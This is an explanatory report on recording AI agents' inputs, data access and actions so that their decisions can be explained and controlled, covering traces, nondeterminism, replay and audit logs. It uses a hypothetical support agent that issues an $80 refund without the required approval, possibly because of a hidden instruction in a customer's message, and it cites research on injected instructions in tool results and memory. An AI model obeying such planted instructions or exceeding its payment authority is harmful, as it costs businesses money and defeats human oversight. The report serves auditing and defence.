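# Runtime Visibility into AI Systems: Recording Inputs, Data Access and Actions to Explain and Control Decisions

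## What runtime visibility means and what it is supposed to make possible

Runtime visibility is the ability to see, during or after a run, what an AI system received, which data it accessed and what it did. It matters most for agents, which are language models that repeatedly call software tools, read the results and act on them. A company might give an agent access to customer files, a payment system and an order database, and let it finish most tasks without anyone watching each step. Explaining the agent's actions later depends heavily on what the system recorded at the time.

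In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares this to an old problem in law, that people who delegate work then know less about it than whoever is doing it. Kolt makes visibility one of three principles for governing agents, but warns that monitoring may not work well on systems whose decisions are hard to interpret and that act too fast for human supervisors to keep up. Other writers go further and treat visibility as a precondition for explaining or controlling AI decisions. How far that is true depends first on how an agent works, and then on what "explain" and "control" mean.

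### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. Everything else falls to the harness, the ordinary code around the model, which assembles its input, runs the actions it requests and stores its memory. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", LLM being short for large language model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In outline it goes like this:

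1. The harness assembles the context, meaning the full input for one call to the model: instructions, conversation history, documents and earlier tool results.
2. The model generates an output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually samples each token from a set of probabilities, so the same context can lead to different outputs.
3. If the output is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it is a tool call, a structured request such as "look up this order" or "refund $80", the harness runs the corresponding function.
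4. The harness appends the request and its result to the context and calls the model again.

A trace is an ordered record of these steps, with linked entries for the model calls and tool calls. It can get long, since an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

The user's message is often a small part of the context. In Codex, Bolin explains, it comes after a system message, tool definitions, model-specific instructions, a description of file permissions and network access, further instructions gathered from several sources, and a note on the working directory. Someone who reads only the chat transcript therefore misses much of what the model received.

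Every model has a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. When a conversation approaches that limit, the harness replaces older material with something shorter, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose subtle details that turn out to matter later. Codex now compacts automatically, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that humans cannot read.

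### An $80 refund

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's AI support agent refunds $80 to a customer without approval, although current policy requires a person to approve any refund above $50. The document store that the agent searches still contains an outdated help page that gives the limit as $100. A week later, a finance reviewer opens the ordinary log and finds one line with the amount, the time and the name of a service account, the shared login that the support software uses to reach the payment system.

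At least four explanations fit:

- The context held the correct $50 rule, and on most runs the model would have asked for approval. This was an unlucky sample.
- A search returned the outdated page and the model applied its $100 limit, under which $80 needs no approval.
- The conversation had grown long, and compaction replaced the passage containing the $50 rule with a summary that dropped the limit.
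- The customer's message contained a hidden instruction, perhaps in text too small or pale for a person to notice, stating that a manager had already approved the refund.

All four explanations would have left the same line in the log. Given that the refund went through, that line is equally likely under each, so by Bayes' rule reading it doesn't change their relative odds. But the remedies differ, and the retailer might need a hard check in the payment code, a cleaner document store, a better summariser or a security investigation. It might need two of these at once, because if a summary drops the $50 rule, nothing is left to contradict an outdated page.

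Research on agents suggests that this range of possible causes is realistic. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark in which annotators mark the causes of agents' actions, includes cases where the primary cause was in stored memory, a user's instruction or material that came with a tool. In one example, an instruction in persistent memory caused the agent to disclose information much later, and the tool calls in between only carried it out. In another, an agent completed its proper task despite an instruction injected into a tool result. So even if the reviewer found a hidden instruction in the customer's message, that would not be enough to show that it caused the agent's action.

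### Three questions called "explaining a decision"

Someone who asks why the agent paid the refund may want to know what happened, which part of the input made the difference, or what the model computed internally. People call the answer to any of these questions an "explanation", but evidence that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

A good trace shows what happened in a run, including which documents the search returned, what the summary contained, which tool call the model produced and what the payment system sent back. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining an agent's behaviour requires explaining the whole trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and observations, because a run can fail through steps that each look reasonable. The paper compares two approaches on agent benchmarks, including a simulated airline service desk.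 SHAP and LIME, standard methods for scoring how much each feature contributed to a prediction, could indicate which broad behaviours, such as choosing tools correctly, went with success across many runs. They could not reliably identify the rule that a particular failed run had broken, whereas grading each trace against a rubric could. The comparison is a little uneven because the features in the agent tests were those broad behaviours, not passages of the agent's context, so it is little evidence about attribution methods that work inside a single run.

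Such methods try to identify which input made the difference, a task usually called context attribution. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) proposes two stages. The method first looks for components, such as a tool output or a retrieved memory, whose arrival in the context sharply shifted the probability of the action the agent eventually took. It then searches those components for the sentences that mattered. In the refund case, the probability of an unapproved payment might jump when the outdated page arrives and barely move when the customer's message does. If the summary repeats the $100 figure from the page, the page is the origin of the figure and the summary only repeats it. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) makes this distinction by looking for the step that established a piece of information and passing over steps that only repeated it or acted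 on it. The paper adds that a "causal source" in this sense is not a finding about the model's internal computation.

Mechanistic interpretability studies that computation by trying to identify the structures inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts this aim with asking which inputs merely correlate with an output, and notes that most detailed analyses so far cover small models, narrow tasks or synthetic tests. The findings also tend to be partial. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers may locate a component that retrieves a fact about Paris without knowing whether other components also help retrieve it. This work also explains a single step of inference, as Chaduvula and colleagues point out, whereas the outdated page may have entered the refund agent's context many steps before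 the payment. The finance reviewer probably does not need an account of the model's internal computation, but a researcher needs one to learn whether the model recognised the conflict between two refund limits.

### From visibility to accountability

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. This definition is suited to regulators and is broad enough to include how many banks rely on agents. Runtime visibility is the part that concerns particular runs. The paper distinguishes visibility from explainability, which it treats as whether one can understand why a system generated a particular output. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) observes that many writers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably; where the two differ, interpretability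 is a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision, and explainability refers to the techniques that help.

Three more terms come from Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for any violation. Auditability is a property of the system, which has to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for that to be possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. They write the verdict of a defensible audit as

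*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

where *s* is the action under audit, *c* the circumstances of its execution, *ν* the finding (comply or violate), *r* the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* the guarantee protecting the record against alteration. The retailer's reviewer has a thin version of *s* and nothing else. A shared service account is not an *r*, since any number of programs may use it.

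*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) treats accountability as apportioning responsibility for an occurrence and determining who owes an explanation for it. The answer is generally a person or an organisation; in law, a component cannot owe anyone compensation. The paper predates language-model agents and considers chains of connected systems. For example, a faulty sensor might feed a predictive model, whose output goes into a database that another model queries before triggering an action elsewhere. The paper proposes decision provenance, which applies methods for recording the history of data to the whole "decision pipeline": the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its downstream consequences. Investigators could use the record afterwards to find where a problem began, and examine the model closely only if the record pointed to it. Software could also use the record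 live, for instance to stop a model from processing data that came from a different kind of source than its training data.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) widened the record to include people and organisations, from the decision to buy a system through to later investigations of it. It draws on English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. That law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and courts mostly examine the process, asking for example whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and relied on nothing irrelevant or factually wrong. The paper borrows this approach but does not propose imposing public-law standards on private firms. In the refund example, the approach would let a reviewer fault the process because the outdated page was in the input, whatever the model did with it.

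For this to work, the record has to capture what happens in practice, which often differs from what the manuals prescribe. Cobbe and colleagues also warn against incomplete and indiscriminate records. Incomplete records can lead reviewers to look for the fault in the wrong place. For example, if a log kept the retrieved pages but discarded the customer's message, a reviewer would naturally suspect the outdated page, even after an attack. Indiscriminate records give reviewers too much material and endanger privacy.

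Chan and colleagues extended the discussion to agents with three measures, which they offer for study rather than immediate adoption. Agent identifiers show that an output or request comes from an AI agent, and possibly which one, so the payment system would receive more than the name of a shared account. Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens and can flag or block it. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs for later investigation, with the level of detail depending on the risk.

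### The precondition claim

The strong claim for runtime visibility is that a system's decisions cannot be explained or controlled without records of what it received, accessed and did. Nian and colleagues come close to this claim with their thesis that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". But that thesis is nearly true by definition, because they define auditability as the property that makes accountability possible. The substantive questions are which records a system must keep and whether anything else could replace them.

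Some information can apparently be recovered without the usual logs and labels. Nian and colleagues report experiments in which an auditor worked out which of several agents had written each part of a text after these were gone. With agent names removed, the method attributed 21 to 24 percent of the material correctly, compared with 4 percent or less for the alternatives. But it relies on a statistical signal that the system plants in the text while generating it, so the auditor does have a kind of record. The method also doesn't help determine whether anyone broke a policy.

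The strong form is harder to defend for control. Chan and colleagues stress that real-time monitoring does not require storing activity logs, just as a messaging service can delete abusive messages on sight without keeping the chats. A few lines of payment code could hold every refund above $50 until a manager approves it. That code would have stopped the $80 refund whichever of the four explanations was true, without showing which one was. A defender of the strong form can reply that the code still needs access to the amount and the approval status, so control needs visibility even where it does not need storage. The defender can add that live checks suit clear rules and problems that can be recognised immediately, and that analysts often need logs to discover which new behaviours to check for.

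The weak form holds only that some questions cannot be decided without particular records. Nian and colleagues give a small proof of this for rules that a machine can check, such as "a refund above $50 requires prior approval". If checking the rule requires some field *f*, and *f* is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, the result is ⊥ (undecidable from the record) rather than "comply" or "violate". They admit that this is not a deep result, but it means that logging more steps does not help if they all lack *f*. The retailer could log the amount, time and account of a million refunds and still be unable to show from the log whether anyone had approved any of them.

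The proof concerns only what a reviewer can determine from the record, since the reviewer could still telephone the manager. It also covers only rules with a definite list of required fields, which "treat customers fairly" does not have. And it shows what a missing field prevents, but not that a full set of fields is enough. A complete copy of the context would rule out the outdated page as a cause if the search had never returned it. If the context contained both the page and a hidden instruction, the copy would not show which one influenced the model. An unlucky sample would be even harder to identify, because the saved text of one run does not show how often the model would have asked for approval given the same context.

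## Why an AI decision is hard to trace after the fact

Unlike the refund agent, most ordinary software does the same thing whenever it starts from the same input and stored state. Suppose the retailer had written its refund rule as conventional code that holds any payment over the limit unless someone has approved it. If an $80 refund was wrongly paid without approval, the cause would have to be in the code, the input or the stored state, such as a settings file where someone had entered the limit as $100. An engineer could enter the same amount with the same settings, get the same result, and find the branch in the code that released the payment.

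Ordinary software can also give different results from one run to the next, so this variation does not by itself set AI apart. When a program runs several threads at once, or runs across several machines, the result can depend on which thread or machine reaches a piece of data first. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that supercomputing researchers have long catalogued these data races, along with differences in thread scheduling and rounding, and have proposed ways to replay a run exactly. Programmers call tests "flaky" when they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on identical code.

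Once an engineer has captured the bad run, a data race is easier to explain than a language model's decision. With a data race, the engineer can usually find the place in the source code where a programmer forgot to lock something, and reading it explains the failure. A language model has no such line because it computes its output from a very large set of numbers learned in training, none of which is a readable rule such as "refunds above $50 need approval". An engineer tracing the refund may therefore be unable to repeat the run, and even a successful repeat won't reveal a readable rule that links the input to the output.

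### Where variation enters

Two runs of an agent can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with chance inside the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, separate the layers at which a difference can enter. For the refund agent, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| Layer | What can differ between runs | Possible effect on the refund | What must stay fixed for a repeat |
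|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random draw that picks each token | One run pays, another asks for approval | Random state and sampling settings |
| Model serving | Rounding, other requests on the server, model version | The odds of paying shift slightly | Hardware, numerical routines, version |
| Context construction | Retrieved documents, memory, summaries, available tools | The outdated help page turns up in only one run | The full context |
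| Parsing and orchestration | Parser rules, retries, timeouts | A retry after a timeout produces a different tool call | Harness version, application state, timing |
| Tools and environment | Databases, web pages, the clock, user replies | The order lookup returns a different amount | Frozen or recorded responses |

Making one layer repeatable does not make the others repeatable. Setting a seed, the number that starts a random number generator, can make the sampling repeat, but someone can still edit the order database. Of the four explanations for the $80 refund, only the unlucky sample comes from token sampling. The outdated page and the summary that omitted the limit enter when the harness builds the context, and the hidden instruction comes from outside with the customer's message.

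Hydari and Iqbal also give a small formal model of the loop. At the start of round *r* the agent has a state

*S*ᵣ = (*G*, *C*ᵣ, *M*ᵣ, *Tools*ᵣ, *E*ᵣ)

where *G* is the user's goal, *C*ᵣ the conversation so far, *M*ᵣ memory and retrieved material, *Tools*ᵣ the available tools, and *E*ᵣ the environment, which includes things like the order database and the clock. The model produces an output *Y*ᵣ. The harness parses that output into an action *A*ᵣ, the environment returns an observation *O*ᵣ, and the harness updates the state:

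*S*ᵣ → *Y*ᵣ → *A*ᵣ → *O*ᵣ → *S*ᵣ₊₁

An observation depends on both the action and the environment at that moment, so the same lookup can return different results an hour apart. The state also includes information outside the model's context, because the harness passes only some of the state to the model.

The output has two descriptions, depending on how much one holds fixed. Before anyone fixes the random state, it is a draw from a distribution:

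*Y*ᵣ ~ *D*(*P*(· | *S*ᵣ))

Here *P* gives the model's probabilities for each possible token and *D* is the decoding procedure that turns those probabilities into actual tokens. Computers normally make the random choice with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose numbers look random but follow entirely from its internal state. Let *R*ᵣ be that internal state. Once it is fixed, the output is an ordinary function:

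*Y*ᵣ = *D*(*P*(· | *S*ᵣ), *R*ᵣ)

It can be correct to call these systems either random or deterministic. They are deterministic only if the weights, context, decoding settings and numerical environment all stay the same, and the numerical environment is the hardest to keep the same.

### How a near-tie flips

For each candidate token *i*, the model computes a raw score *z*ᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

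*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread across the possible tokens. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a support agent has four possible next tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At *T* = 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. The decoder then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. The lookup covers about 0 to 0.64 and escalation about 0.64 to 0.84, so a draw of 0.50 looks up the order, while a draw of 0.70 escalates the case. Halving the temperature raises the lookup's probability to about 87 percent, and doubling it lowers that probability to about 45 percent.

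As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest score. Software that offers a temperature of exactly zero usually skips the draw and takes the top token, a method called greedy decoding. It is natural to assume that this makes the output repeatable, and when one option leads clearly it usually does. Trouble starts when two scores are almost equal. Here is an invented case in which the refund agent's scores differ very slightly between two runs:

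| Next token | Score, run A | Probability at *T* = 1 | Score, run B | Probability at *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | 12.0000 | 48.2% | 11.9375 | 45.3% |
| Pay the refund | 11.9375 | 45.3% | 12.0000 | 48.2% |
| Look up the order | 10.0000 | 6.5% | 10.0000 | 6.5% |

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) removes the random draw, but a tiny numerical difference can then raise the chance of an unapproved payment from zero to 100%. With sampling at *T* = 1, the same difference raises that chance by about three percentage points.

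The difference of 0.0625 is realistic. Many systems store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only a few significant digits, and 0.0625 is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers at this size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports that this was also the smallest non-zero disturbance in a small BF16 model when the number of requests processed together changed. In a related test with another 16-bit format, the paper compared 32,640 token choices made alone and in a batch of 32. Only 62 flipped, all of them among the 4.3 percent of choices where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other.

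### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for every token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the order of additions changes between two runs of the same request mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes requests together in batches to save time, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The routines a model uses to generate text normally return identical bits when run twice on identical inputs, but they choose how to split up their sums partly by batch size. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes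 the order as depending on how a graphics processor schedules its parallel threads, a popular explanation that the Thinking Machines paper argues misses the main cause.

Most systems in ordinary use are not batch-invariant, which means that the result of a request can depend on what else shares its batch. The retailer's agent could therefore pay a refund on a busy afternoon that it would have held at night, even though no information passed between customers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiment supports this account. They ran each sequence alone twice before putting it in a batch, and the two solo runs always chose the same tokens.

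Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further splits followed. After the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were the same.

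Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. They ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 (16 bits, but with finer steps) and FP32 (32 bits). For one reasoning model on a set of only 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. On 30 problems, 9 points is fewer than three answers. On a larger set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

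The text varied much more than the accuracy did. On the 500 problems, over 90 percent of the model's answers differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model assigned a probability of 49.75 percent to "know" and 43.91 percent to "have" under one configuration. Under another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 percent against 46.64 percent for "know". Most such differences probably change only the wording, but someone reading a trace can't be sure of that, especially when the next token selects a tool.

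Rounding can also change outputs at temperatures above zero. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities in four models and found that they vary noticeably between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less close to 0 or 1. A fixed seed may therefore fail to reproduce a sampled run, because a small shift in the probabilities can change which token the same random draw selects.

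### What repeatable computation costs

Engineers can remove most of this numerical variation, and the resulting slowdown has shrunk quickly. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds on a job that normally took 26, and improving one routine cut that to 42. Computing everything in FP32 roughly doubles both memory and time, according to Yuan and colleagues. They also propose storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32, which uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of diverging answers below 3.4 percent.

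Making one request's output repeatable can also slow the other requests on the same server. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a server producing 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the server had to use the slower routines for all of them, and throughput fell by 56 percent to about 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates tokens the fast way and then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks, so that the sums are always done in the same order. If a token does not match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of requests need no correction, and only requests that ask for repeatability incur the extra computation.

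By November 2026 the slowdown was smaller still. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that many fast routines are already batch-invariant on their own, and that results vary because the software chooses between routines according to the batch. Their system holds constant the few values on which that choice depends. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving systems. They also found that, with one of those systems in its standard settings, changing only the load changed the model's answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. *Vosti* (2026) formally establishes repeatability for each request under stated assumptions, instead of relying on tests alone.

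Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the model to leave wider gaps between its top two tokens, rather than changing the server. This cut the share of generated sequences that differed between solo and batched runs from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The 4 to 17 percent slowdown from changing the server looks preferable, at least for anyone who controls the server.

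Batch invariance lets an investigator reproduce the model's part of a run from the context, seed, settings and software version. Without it, reproducing the $80 refund exactly could also require knowing which other requests were on the server at each token, which a retailer is unlikely to know. But a retailer that rents a model depends on the provider to offer batch invariance. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only their best effort to reproduce the output, since the underlying system can change.

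Joshi and colleagues argue against aiming for identical outputs, because a language model represents a range of possible outputs and forcing it to give one fixed answer hides what it might do. A dangerous output that appears once in a hundred samples may never appear under greedy decoding. They would rather have stable frequencies across repeated runs, or stable meaning, than identical bits. This is a good argument against testing an agent with one greedy run, but a much weaker one against repeatable computation, which is compatible with sampling many outputs. Xin and colleagues reproduced sampled outputs bit for bit by fixing the seed, and a tester could run the same system with a thousand different seeds to see the range. In the notation above, one fixes *R*ᵣ to reproduce a run and varies it to learn how often that kind of run occurs.

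### How small differences grow over a run

An agent makes many choices in a row, so even rare differences add up. Suppose a run has 50 steps and each step independently comes out the same on a second attempt with probability 0.98. The whole run then repeats with probability

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36 percent. With 200 steps the figure falls below 2 percent. A probability of 0.98 may sound low for a well-behaved agent, but a choice between two options that goes the same way 99 percent of the time matches across two runs only about 98 percent of the time (0.99² + 0.01²). To have a 95 percent chance of repeating all 50 steps, each step would need to match about 99.9 percent of the time.

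*Agentic Security* (2026) gives a general bound on repeatability for agents that test computer systems for weaknesses. If a run contains *L* sampled decisions and the most repeatable of them recurs with probability *κ*, the chance that two runs agree throughout is at most *κ*ᴸ. Because this bound falls exponentially as *L* grows, the paper recommends replacing the model's decisions with fixed rules where possible, for instance in sorting files. The retailer could do the same by having ordinary code look up the refund limit.

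Real steps are not independent, because an early difference changes the context for everything after it. The calculation still holds if 0.98 is the chance that a step repeats given that all earlier steps have, but it doesn't show how much two runs differ after their first difference. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied this with 60,000 runs of coding agents, giving each agent the same 500 software problems ten times. The same agent's success rate could differ by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on which of its ten attempts one looked at. Setting the temperature to zero mostly delayed the first difference between runs and did not remove the spread in success rates. For one agent, the median position of that first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th.

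In one example, two runs at temperature zero had to change part of Django, a framework for building websites. Their reasoning matched for 93 tokens. Then one run proposed to search for a particular class and the other to check the source code, which looks like only a difference in phrasing. The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and eventually put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. An investigator comparing only the final results would be unlikely to guess that the runs diverged at the 94th token.

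The runs in this study did not use compaction, in which an agent summarises its own history. Compaction creates another point where runs can diverge, but the study did not measure how much divergence it adds.

Exact repetition is a strict standard, and many runs that differ in detail reach the same outcome. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 traces from six models and found that agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order and varied mainly in the arguments, the details they filled in. This variation matters less when the argument is the wording of a search than when it is the amount of a payment. Outcomes also change. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature zero.

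Identical outcomes can also hide differences in what an agent did. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) gave clinical agents the same cases several times. In one set of tests with sampling, 43 groups of repeated runs placed medical orders. The values in those orders differed between runs in 28 groups, including three where a dose differed. Across all the tests, 38 groups had different orders but the same overall verdict, and in 36 of those every run failed. Someone who saw only the five failures in one of those groups would have concluded that the agent behaved consistently.

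### Replay and re-execution

Engineers often say they will "run it again" to find out what went wrong. This can mean several things, and the evidence they get depends on which they do.

A replay steps through the run using the recorded outputs, without calling the model again. A replay of the refund agent's run would produce the same tool call every time because it reads that call from the record. The replay can show what the model received and returned, whether the harness parsed the output correctly, and that the payment code let an $80 request through without checking for approval. It cannot show whether the model would have made the same request on another attempt.

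A replay is only as reliable as the record it uses. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder whose replay stops with an error as soon as the run departs from the record, so that nobody mistakes a partly new run for the original. Hidden state, such as a clock or database reading that a tool used but the record omits, is harder to detect. The tool's recorded result is still available, but running the tool again may give a different one.

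*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a useful variant, a tool that takes some steps from the record and runs the rest live with new code. Chawla and Koul tested it on six small recorded incidents. In one, an agent had taken the amount of a refund from the order number. The tool replayed the model's bad request and then ran the payment code live, once unchanged and once with a new limit. In all six incidents, the test failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. A comparison test that took every step from the record failed both versions, because it returned the recorded bad result without running the repair. The incidents were simple, with simulated models and no loops or retries, so they show that the method works but give little indication of how many faults it would catch in practice. The method is still attractive for the retailer, because it can check a payment limit against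 a real mistake without making the model repeat it.

Re-execution runs the model again from the recorded state. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes running an agent again as a new experiment, because providers change their models and the first run's result does not determine the second's. A single re-execution that ends in a request for approval therefore does not show that the log was wrong or that the fault is gone. Many re-executions are far more informative because they estimate how often the agent pays without approval. If it does so in 3 of 100 runs from the same context, an unlucky sample is a plausible explanation, whereas 95 of 100 would mean that something in the context or the model makes the payment likely.

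Even if none of 100 re-executions produced an unapproved refund, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For an agent that handles 10,000 similar requests, that could mean nearly 300 unapproved refunds. The estimate also applies only to the model used in the re-executions. If the provider has replaced the model since the incident, the retailer learns only how the new one behaves.

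To re-execute more than one step, an experimenter must decide what the tools should return. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls real tools again, from a controlled rerun in a frozen environment. In a live rerun, a change in the result may come from the agent or from new data. A frozen environment rules out new data, but a list of saved responses is not enough, because the agent may request something it did not request originally. The experimenter needs a rule for answering new requests and must reset anything an earlier attempt changed. Tools that move money must run in a sandbox so that investigating a mistaken refund does not issue more refunds.

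Altered re-execution deliberately changes something, such as removing the outdated help page, and compares how often the outcome occurs with and without the change. If unapproved payments drop from 95 in 100 runs to 2 in 100, the page made a difference in that context. Only this one of the three procedures directly tests whether something in the model's input caused the outcome, but it does not show how the model used the page.

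### Would a complete record close the gap?

An engineer might argue that tracing an AI decision only requires better logging. On this view, a decision becomes as traceable as any other computation if the operator saves the context, tool results, random state, software versions and weights, and runs the model on a batch-invariant server.

With a complete record, engineers can trace faults in much of the system as they would in any other program. The harness is ordinary code, so if it dropped the $50 limit while parsing a document, or sent a request twice after a timeout, an engineer can use the record to find the faulty line. The model's part can be repeatable too. Hydari and Iqbal argue that two copies with the same weights, context and random state compute the same probabilities and draw the same token, so their contexts are still identical at the next step, and so on to the end.

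This lets the reviewer reproduce the $80 refund as many times as they like. When they step through the repeated run in the conventional program, they reach a comparison between an amount and a limit. In the model, they follow a long series of multiplications and additions to two scores, 12.0000 and 11.9375. They can inspect every intermediate number, but none is labelled to show which rule was applied or ignored.

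The near-tie shows how a complete record could even mislead the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer establishes that the agent would have asked for approval if the server had been less busy. The batch was then a cause of the payment, in the sense that a different batch would have prevented it. But making the server batch-invariant would only make this tie fall the same way every time. The retailer's model would still rate paying without approval about as highly as asking for it. To find out why, someone has to change the model's input and see whether the scores change.

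## Recording what the model was given and which data it drew on

Testing a change to the refund agent's input requires knowing what the original input was. The customer's message is usually a small part of it, as in Codex. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a set of coding-agent runs that averaged about 104,000 tokens and 230 turns. Only one of those turns came from the user, and the agent and its tools produced the rest. A support agent gets more messages from its customer, but a single order lookup or help-page search can still add far more text than the customer typed.

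### What to save for each model call

The most important thing to save is the exact text, with any images, that the harness sent to the model. If only parts are saved, such as the customer's message and the name of a prompt template, a reviewer has to rebuild the context from them. The rebuilt context will be wrong if anyone has edited the template or the help pages since the refund, and the reviewer may not notice.

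The exact text is not enough either. It arrives as one long string, in which a sentence about refunds could be an instruction from the retailer, a passage from a help page or a memory of last month's chat. The settings that shaped the output are not in the string at all. An input record therefore needs several parts:

| What to save | What it could settle about the $80 refund |
|---|---|
| Exact assembled context, in order | Whether the $50 rule was in front of the model at all |
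| System instructions, with their version | Whether the retailer had told the agent to ask for approval |
| Tool definitions | Whether the payment tool had a field for an approval |
| Model and configuration version | Whether a later test uses the same system |
| Decoding settings, including any seed | How much room there was for chance |
| Retrieved passages, with document versions | Whether the $100 figure came from the outdated page |
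| Memory entries, with their origin | Whether an earlier conversation supplied a limit or an approval |

The harness can keep one copy of a help page and put its content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, in each call's record instead of saving the page again. If someone edits the page, its hash no longer matches the recorded one.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and sorts what agent logs can contain into five kinds: the state of the agents and their workflow, inputs and results, runtime figures such as timing and cost, any reasoning the agent stated, and permissions. The review doesn't count a method as recording inputs and results if it saves only identifiers, timestamps and a status. By that standard, the retailer's one-line log has no input record.

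### Eight places where information moves

A saved context shows what the model received, but not how it came to contain one thing and lack another. To cover this, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose writing a record every time the harness moves information. They divide an agent's state among four stores. The working context is the input for the next model call, together with the computations that the model's server has cached for it. Session history is the full transcript of one run. Persistent memory lasts from one run to the next, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as the order database. Eight kinds of transfer connect these stores:

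| Transfer | What happens | How the refund agent could go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result or other outside content enters the context | A hidden instruction comes in | Source, labels, hash, the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions, tool definitions and memories | It loads last year's instructions | Hash of each item, which rules code also enforces, why it admitted each memory |
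| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older text | The summary omits the $50 limit | Identifiers and constraints kept or dropped, pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later runs | It saves a false claim of approval | Source passages, labels, who wrote it, any verification |
| Consolidation | The memory system merges and rewrites entries | "The customer says a manager approved" becomes "a manager approved" | Sources of the new entry, its authority, the entries it replaced |
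| Action | A tool call changes the environment | The agent pays | Tool, arguments, origin of the inputs, approval, time |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Discarded text still affects the model | Identifiers of the restored state and the server's cache, effects already committed |
| Delegation | The agent passes part of the task to another agent | The second agent gets the order but not the limit | Task, labels and permissions passed on, result returned |

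Shah and Kathrotia group the failures into three modes: a transfer can admit unchecked content, lose something while rewriting, or restore a state incompletely. They propose one format for all eight transfers, with six groups of fields:

1. the type of transfer, the session and step, the time, and a hash of the previous record, which helps to expose tampering;
2. the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, and any approval in force, including how often the agent has already used it;
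3. identifiers, hashes and labels of what went in;
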